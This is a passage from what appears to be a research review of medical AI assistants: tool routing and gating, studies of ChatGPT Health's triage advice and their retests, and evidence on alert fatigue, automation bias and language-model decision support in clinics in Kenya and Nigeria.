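Ashraf and colleagues attribute most of the models' lost performance to poor control of the tools rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The first error was technical, such as a badly formed request, in 58% of failures and a poor choice of tool in 42%. In 99% of runs, the model made fewer tool calls than the reference sequence contained. On a question about how doctors detect cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, GPT-5.4 skipped reading the labels in the image and gave a generic, incomplete answer.

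However, GPT-5.4 scored higher with no tools than with the right tool at every step, so the 99% is not a rate of missed calls. The models may not have needed many of the calls they left out. One plausible reason is that a model gets more information from an image than from a tool's short description of it.

The technical errors may also reflect the test set-up. The test used ReAct-style prompting, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool requests and must follow a set format. Gemini 3 Flash followed that format only about 3% of the time, which suggests a mismatch between model and framework more than an inability to use tools. All the leading models tested also now have successors.

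The comparison in the table is still worth copying. A builder can run an assistant on the same questions three times, with its own routing, with the right tool supplied, and with no tools. If supplying the right tool helps a lot, the assistant has a routing problem. If the assistant does best with no tools, better routing won't fix the problem, and the builder should check the tools.

### Choosing among competing tools

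An assistant may know that it needs a chest X-ray model and still pick the wrong one. Saha and colleagues built ToolSelect to make this choice. For each candidate model, it keeps a few dozen X-rays with the correct answers and that model's predictions. When a new X-ray arrives, ToolSelect scores each model mainly by how it did on similar images, and the assistant uses the model with the highest score.

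Saha and colleagues tested ToolSelect on 1,448 queries. In detecting disease on two collections of X-rays, ToolSelect had F1 scores of 43.8% and 59.9%, compared with 13.4% and 24.8% for the best single model. On multiple-choice questions about X-rays, ToolSelect got 72.0% right and the best single model got 63.2%.

Nine of the ten existing routing methods in the comparison did worse on the multiple-choice questions than always using the best single model. Several scored about the same as picking a model at random, which got 46.5% right. A builder should therefore compare any router with a policy of always calling the best tool.

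The results also show the danger of choosing tools by accuracy. The disease-detection model with the highest accuracy on both collections (84% and 76%) had the lowest F1 on both (below 7%). Its accuracy was high because it rarely reported disease and most of the possible findings were absent, but an assistant that relied on it would miss most of the disease present.

ToolSelect's advantage is probably smaller in practice. The team trained it on X-rays from the same collections they used for testing, while most of the individual disease-detection models were trained on other collections. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on images similar to the test images. ToolSelect also scores the candidate models using their predictions for the new X-ray, so all of them have to run before it chooses one. That is practical with small image classifiers but would be slow and take a lot of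 computation with large language models.

### Needless and harmful calls

*ToolGate* studied whether each tool call was worth making. Its agent used an open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, and six image tools, including ones for reading text and finding objects, to answer questions about mostly non-medical images. The agent had to commit to an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other 78.3% of calls didn't change the answer straight away.

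Some of the harm came from the agent accepting wrong tool outputs. In a sample of calls, the researchers found 309 in which the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these (13.9%), which are commission errors. The rate is approximate because another AI model judged whether the tool outputs were correct, and two rounds of its judgements differed on 35% of the sampled calls.

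ToolGate is a small classifier that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. Its input is the text of the agent's work so far and the pending request, without the image or the tool's output. It is meant to follow the previous section's rule of making a call only when the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks. With ToolGate trained on questions from other sources, the agent made 1.0 calls per question instead of 2.7 and processed 36% fewer tokens, while its accuracy hardly changed (71.2% against 70.8%). Training ToolGate on questions from the same benchmarks raised accuracy to 72.5%.

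Asking the agent to judge for itself whether each call was worthwhile lowered its accuracy to 60%, with 5.9 calls per question. A version of ToolGate that based its decisions only on which tool the agent had chosen reached 72.1%. Much of the waste therefore came from particular tools that seldom helped. A builder could find these tools by counting how often each one changes an answer for better or worse.

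Skipping tool calls is riskier in medicine. ToolGate's training labels a call useful only if it immediately corrected a wrong answer in a run that ended correctly, so the classifier can learn to skip calls that help only several steps later. A kidney calculator that usually confirms the assistant's answer would rarely be labeled useful, but it might still prevent a rare and serious overdose.

### The ChatGPT Health test

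When an assistant advises someone to see a doctor, it is routing the case to a person. Under-triage (advice less urgent than the case needs) is then a kind of failure to route, and over-triage (advice more urgent than the case needs) is a kind of unnecessary routing.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

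The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They gave ChatGPT Health each of the resulting 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether there was a barrier to getting care and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already set the correct level from published guidelines. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

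In cases with only one correct urgency level, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale. It was right for 93% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who should see one within 24–48 hours, but for only 48% of emergencies and 35% of patients who could stay at home.

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health told patients who needed emergency care to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The 64 responses cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In the asthma scenario, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health mentioned warning signs but repeatedly gave weight to the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences.

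The team later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these cases lowered the share of emergencies it under-triaged from 52% to 17%. Neither figure shows how often it misses emergencies in general, because both depend on the mix of illnesses the researchers chose. The more useful finding is that it recognised dramatic emergencies but did poorly on an asthma attack that was getting worse.

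ChatGPT Health gave advice that was too urgent in 83 of the 128 responses about patients who could stay at home, but this over-triage is less worrying than it looks. One scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, accounted for 31 of the 83, and advising that person to see a doctor seems reasonable. Including measurements in the message also reduced the share of home-care responses that were too urgent from 95% to 34%.

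### Reassuring companions and crisis messages

Remarks from a friend or relative who played down the symptoms affected ChatGPT Health's recommendations only in the borderline vignettes, which had two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, it departed from its usual recommendation in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

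The researchers told the journal that most of these changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was slim, at 21 of 40. The changes are good evidence that a companion's remarks make the advice less stable, but weak evidence that they make it less urgent. Fewer than 1% of the borderline responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out an important difference by race.

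ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that links to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. The team then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses and never appeared for ten of the 14 versions.

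The crisis banner was unreliable, which is a serious fault, but it did not clearly favour lower-risk patients. It appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, 24% when the patient had active thoughts but no method, and 6% when the thoughts were passive. The 17% and 24% figures each come from a single scenario, and the researchers told the journal's reviewers that they found no systematic relationship with severity. The data therefore support a weaker claim than that of the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, who describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

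A missing banner also doesn't mean the written advice was wrong. In the main test, ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in only one of its 64 responses to psychiatric cases with one correct urgency level.

### The reviewers' criticisms and OpenAI's reply

The journal's reviewers raised several of these problems in their reports on Ramaswamy and colleagues' study. One pointed out that only four vignettes were clear emergencies and that the prompts did not resemble what a patient would type. The same reviewer later argued that 960 responses were not really 960 separate tests, because changing details such as race and gender had made little difference. Another noted that most people ask about less urgent problems and that someone in a true emergency is more likely to call an ambulance.

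The team responded by describing the study as a stress test and adding the textbook emergencies and extra suicide scenarios. They did not take up a suggestion to let ChatGPT Health answer in its own words. They argued that complete, well-organised vignettes probably made the task easier, so performance in real use was unlikely to be better.

OpenAI objected to the format too. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. Mount Sinai says 40 million people a day were using the tool, but that figure probably counts everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

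OpenAI's objection is fair about the format, since the prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. But many people send one message and act on the reply, so the first answer still needs to be safe.

### Retests on later models

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They queried the models directly because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, and they used only the basic form of each vignette, without a companion's remark or a barrier to care. With the original prompt, the models chose an acceptable triage level 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same vignettes.

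The team then changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer. For the four emergency vignettes, the results depended heavily on the format:

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
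| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters | 20.8% |

Two AI models scored the free-text answers by sorting them into the four levels. On the rewritten messages, they put every answer they marked as under-triage in the "24–48 hours" level, even though these answers typically told patients to see someone that day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer told patients to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated this kind of advice as appropriate and safe.

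Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the 52% rate therefore reflects the measurement more than the models. They are largely right about ketoacidosis, which all six models recognised as an emergency every time they had to give a letter. But in the asthma case without measurements, the models sent the patient to the emergency department in only four of 12 runs with the original prompt, and they did no better in any other format. This is the most consistent error in both studies, though doctors might not agree that it is an error. The reviewing doctor doubted that the emergency department was the only right answer.

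The format can also affect results in the other direction. In a separate experiment with an asthma scenario that the team wrote, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper, based on this first experiment, concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but the researchers withdrew that general claim after the larger test. A builder should test an assistant in the format its users will see, because a score from a multiple-choice test could be too high or too low.

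About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on missing information, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test with only one message ends before the patient can reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can get replies to its questions before anyone scores its advice.

In a larger test, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*). The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they advised an assessment within 24–48 hours. They often recognised that the person was getting much worse but advised waiting because a standard warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent.

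Needless urgency was much more common than missed emergencies, accounting for 763 of the 786 wrong answers. The models correctly answered only about 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Some of these errors are debatable, because two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. The models reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so their confidence did not help identify them. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not predict whether its advice on a given vignette was right.

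The psychiatric messages contained every fact needed for the decision and were typically more than 500 words. A person in crisis is unlikely to write such a message, so the 5.5% figure may be too low for real conversations.

### What people do with the advice

An assistant can give the right advice and still fail to get someone to the right place. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* summarises a randomised study of this problem, which Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave members of the public common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. Some used a language model, and the others used their usual sources.

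The language models gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice when they received the scenarios directly, but their accuracy fell dramatically when participants described the scenarios to them. Some participants left out important details or misread the answer. The models contributed to the drop by giving too much weight to a single term or responding differently to similar descriptions. OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

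Newer models may well ask better questions, but they can't stop people from misreading an answer. Conditional advice, like that in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, carries this risk. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who has test strips and understands the result. If the person has no strips and decides to wait, the outcome is the same as if the assistant had failed to send them, even though its advice was correct. A safer answer starts by telling the person to go now unless a test in the next few minutes rules out the danger.

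Participants in Bean and colleagues' study were also acting out scenarios. People with real symptoms know more about how they feel, but they may be frightened or confused. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that followed patients' intentions and the care they then sought. After using an AI symptom checker, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This is compatible with Bean and colleagues' findings, because a system designed for this one task may collect the relevant details more reliably than an open-ended chat. An assistant might therefore do better to let such a tool question the user than to rely on what the user types first.

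### How ChatGPT routes health and crisis conversations

OpenAI has routed questions to stronger models, drawn on connected data and linked users to people. In October 2025, it moved conversations with signs of acute distress from reasoning models to an updated fast model. Improvements in the fast models have since weakened the case for switching to larger ones. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model for free users, performed about as well as OpenAI's frontier models on its own health evaluations. If that holds in ordinary use, moving a health question to a bigger model gains little, and recognising which users need help from a person matters more.

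ChatGPT's health features now emphasise connected data. In July 2026, OpenAI opened them to adults across the United States, who can link Apple Health and supported medical records (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). In November 2026, it announced plugins for healthcare tools and agents that can operate healthcare software for organisations that provide care (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, 2026).

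Giving assistants access to medical records could reduce both missed and needless referrals. The woman on rivaroxaban, for example, would no longer have to remember her creatinine result. But the ChatGPT Health test gives some reason for caution. Adding measurements raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, yet ChatGPT Health missed 56% of emergencies with them and 47% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The crisis banner that disappeared when a message included normal test results is a clearer warning, because normal blood tests are almost no help in judging the risk of suicide. The researchers typed all the measurements into the message, so they did not test how ChatGPT uses a linked record, which may be months old.

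None of these studies measured how often ChatGPT's routing works. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in January, before the wider launch, and had no data on real use. The two retests queried models directly, without the product's router or crisis banner. The three sets of results therefore can't show how many conversations should have reached a stronger model or a crisis line but didn't. To estimate that number, OpenAI would need clinicians to review a random sample of the conversations its system did not route, because a count of routed conversations would leave out the ones it missed.

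## What happens when clinicians work with decision-support systems

Sending a question to the right tool helps only if the person who gets the answer uses it well. Much of the evidence on this comes from decision-support systems, which compare a patient's details with medical rules or data and give clinicians advice during the visit. Clinicians sometimes dismiss good advice from these systems and sometimes follow bad advice.

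### How a drug-interaction alert works

Suppose the 78-year-old woman on rivaroxaban sees her doctor about a sore knee, and the doctor types in a prescription for ibuprofen. The prescribing software checks ibuprofen against every drug on her list, using a table of drug pairs that interact. Ibuprofen and rivaroxaban together raise the risk of bleeding, so an alert appears before the doctor can finish the order. The doctor can cancel the prescription, change it, or override the alert, usually by picking a reason from a menu.

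That alert is useful, but the software matches drug names and usually has no information about why a doctor chose them. If a cardiologist had prescribed her low-dose aspirin alongside rivaroxaban after fitting a stent (a tube that holds an artery open), a similar warning could appear whenever anyone renewed either drug. The interaction is real, but her doctors would already know about it and would have accepted the risk.

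### Good advice ignored

Clinicians override a large share of alerts, often nearly all of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

An override can be the right decision. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed patients' records to judge whether the prescriber had a good reason. The share of overrides they judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert. For drug allergies, it was at least 83% in every study with a separate figure, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. For alerts about kidney function, the four figures were 12%, 27%, 29% and 87.5%. (The review's summary gives 27% as the lowest, but its table includes the 12%.) For drug interactions, the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

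Many allergy alerts waste the prescriber's time, but overriding a kidney alert is often a mistake. All five of the studies that examined harm from inappropriate overrides reported an increase in adverse drug effects.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices' software had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. Some of the other 158 involved drug combinations that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, damage the heart, or lead to serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal. The 68% may not hold for prescribers who override alerts less often.

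*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason they selected, at 33%, was "will monitor as recommended". Choosing that from a menu doesn't show that anyone later did the monitoring, such as ordering a blood test, so a reviewer has to check the patient's record too.

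### Why most alerts are false when danger is rare

Even a careful doctor may override most of the software's alerts. Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are dangerous enough to need changing. If the software flags 90% of the dangerous prescriptions and 10% of the safe ones, it produces 45 useful alerts and 995 false ones. Only about 4% of the alerts are useful, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override about 96% of them.

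The table shows what happens when the builder adjusts the software.

| Dangerous prescriptions flagged | Safe prescriptions flagged | Useful alerts | False alerts | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 995 | 4% |
| 100% | 10% | 50 | 995 | 5% |
| 90% | 1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 70% | 1% | 35 | about 100 | 26% |

Catching every dangerous prescription hardly changes the share of useful alerts, because dangerous prescriptions are so rare. But cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% makes nearly one alert in three useful.

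A doctor who has dismissed 20 pointless warnings in a row may not read the next one, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians miss true alerts along with false ones.

Less sensitive software could therefore prevent more harm. If doctors dismiss 90% of the alerts in the first row without reading them, they will correct only four or five dangerous prescriptions. If doctors trust the software in the last row enough to act on 80% of its useful alerts, they will correct 28, even though it misses 15. These percentages are illustrative, and the actual result depends on how far doctors' attention falls as false alerts increase, which a builder has to measure.

 

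The same applies to an assistant that tells people to see a doctor. If it gives that advice after every question about a headache, users will learn to skip it, including the few who need it.

### Bad advice followed

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

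| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

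These figures probably overstate the problem in an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and that the first 10 cases served to establish its credibility. The experiment also compared radiologists' performance with correct suggestions to their performance with wrong ones, not to unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them.

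*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did compare reading with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This result is more reassuring about experts than the mammogram experiment, but the study was very small.

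Wrong reassurance can be more dangerous than a false alarm because it gives the clinician no reason to look again. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that no cancer was there. They also spent less time looking at the cancers.

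Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspicious spots on mammograms long before current AI systems. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best readers.

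This is consistent with the finding that experience protects against bad advice, because years of experience and skill at a particular task are different things. The best readers get the most cases right on their own, so bad advice can turn more of their answers wrong. An aid that misses a subtle cancer does no extra damage if the reader would have missed it too. Builders should therefore report results separately for strong and weak users, since a small average benefit could hide a large loss among the strong ones.

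Telling people that advice comes from a machine may not protect them from bad advice. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried. In their own experiment, Roy and colleagues found that AI agents can also give up correct answers in response to false findings.

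### Doctors given wrong chatbot advice

Training doctors to question AI doesn't prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

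Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. Doctors in the error-free group chose the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. These averages cover all six cases, although the second group received flawed recommendations in only three. If the flaws did not affect the other three cases, they lowered the rate of correct first choices by about 29 percentage points in the cases where they appeared.

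ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The results show that a short course and the freedom to ignore the chatbot's advice are not enough protection against its errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with a partly wrong chatbot do worse than doctors with none.

### The average effect on care

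On average, decision support has brought modest benefits. Kwan and colleagues pooled 108 controlled studies, mostly of rule-based systems, in the *BMJ* in 2020. The systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In studies that measured results such as blood pressure control, the median improvement was only 0.3 points. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024, describes the alerts' effect on patients as unproven.

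Adding a doctor to an AI system doesn't reliably improve its results. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One would expect this if doctors reject some of the AI's correct answers and accept some of its wrong ones. But a hospital may still need doctors to collect the information that the AI uses.

### AI Consult in Kenya

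The largest tests of language-model decision support come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's system, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the patient's record during the visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to open, and red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a pop-up for each red alert, but they still made the decision.

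In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult in early 2025. Independent doctors rated the records of a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found relative reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it.

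The raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A bigger limitation is that the raters judged written records, so software that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

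Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the effect on patients more directly in a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group.

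After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement.

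Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no clear difference in specific decisions such as correct antibiotic use, inappropriate malaria treatment or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Both Penda studies found better records, but neither found a clear improvement in how patients fared.

The trial also shows that clinicians can ignore advice even when most of it is good. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about how far to follow the advice were justified in 28.4% of cases. False alerts can't be the main explanation, so making alerts more accurate won't be enough to get clinicians to act on them.

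### A second opinion in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied a language model's advice at two clinics in Kano. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then read the model's feedback and could revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions without being told which was which, so the ratings could draw on more than a written record.

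The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors who had seen the patients found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change. Slightly fewer plans omitted needed medication, but unhelpful tests became more common.

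The feedback had similarly mixed effects on laboratory testing. It led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine infection tests, with only one positive result for each type. For the malaria test that would have been positive, the model's feedback was to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

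Academic doctors who only read the notes were more impressed. For 59 patients whose plans had especially high or changed ratings, the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had examined the same patients saw no significant improvement. The academic doctors had more training and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure, so they may have been right about some of these cases. Still, the disagreement is a reason for caution about any study that judges decision support from notes alone, including the first one at Penda.

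The study also measured how well the health workers filtered the advice. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers adopted 37% of the changes that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it away, so they barely distinguished between the two. The study used the clinic doctor's plan as the standard and GPT-5 to classify the suggestions, which limits the findings, but they still give little support to the idea that a human reviewer will catch an AI's mistakes.

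### Timing

None of these studies changed one design feature at a time, so the evidence on design is indirect, and the most detailed comes from Penda. In early tests, AI Consult checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the check to when a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis.

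After the launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the advice was arriving too late, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Clinicians also needed the green tick, because without it they waited in case a warning was still coming.

At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. After Penda sped up the advice and ran a coaching campaign, the rate fell to 20% for clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% for the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards. Because Penda made these changes together, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from faster advice, coaching or practice.

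The coaching included telling clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That encourages them to act on good alerts but could also lead them to follow bad ones. In the later trial, the panel rated about 4% of the red-alert advice as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. A clinic that tracks unresolved alerts should therefore also count how often clinicians correctly reject an alert.

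### Specificity

Penda also made its red alerts more selective, because early versions produced too many about details missing from the patient's history. The team relaxed the requirement for those details but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Poly and colleagues similarly suggest cutting back on allergy and duplicate-drug alerts first, because clinicians usually have good reason to override them.

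When a system gives fewer alerts, it is more important that users don't treat the absence of an alert as approval. In the first Penda study, raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. The colours were informative, but green did not reliably mean that the treatment was correct. For decisions about which tests to order, the colours did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones at all.

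### Explanation

Researchers often recommend explaining advice, but the studies here don't show that explanations help. Poly and colleagues propose giving the reason for each alert. Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each AI output and teaching users how the system reasons, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the mammogram experiment. Neither study tested its proposal. AI Consult gives a reason with every alert, yet clinicians often failed to follow good advice. In Nigeria, 44% of the health workers found the model's advice too long.

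An explanation could even make bad advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the untested concern that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse. The most useful explanation is probably one the reader can check quickly. A pharmacist could catch a wrong weight from "Clearance is 45 mL/min, using a weight of 62 kg", but not from a paragraph about why kidney function matters.

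### Recording one's own answer first

The Nigerian health workers wrote down their own plan for every patient before they saw the advice, and still adopted harmful suggestions nearly as often as helpful ones. Asking clinicians to do this seems a sensible defence against automation bias, but the study can't show whether it helped, because no worker saw the advice first.

Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gave their own ratings before reassessing the mammograms with AI. They sometimes changed a rating after the AI pointed out something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Giving an initial answer doesn't stop people from accepting the AI's reassurance without looking at the image again.

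The clearer benefit of recording the first answer is that it makes commission errors visible. Without the original plans, Abaluck and colleagues could not have worked out which suggestions the health workers adopted or whether the changes helped. An assistant can likewise save its answer before each tool call so that a reviewer can later check which version was right.

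## Settling a disagreement between the assistant and the tool

In the earlier drug-interaction example, the assistant gets 8% of yes/no questions wrong and the tool gets 5% wrong. On 1,000 questions within the tool's scope, the assistant makes 80 errors and the tool makes 50. How often they disagree depends on how many questions both get wrong.

If the errors are independent, the tool is also wrong on 5% of the 80 questions the assistant gets wrong, which makes 4 shared errors. The assistant alone is wrong on 76 questions and the tool alone on 46, so they disagree 122 times. But if the assistant learned about interactions from much the same sources that the tool's makers used, and the two share 30 errors, they disagree only 70 times.

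| | Independent errors | 30 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 122 | 70 |
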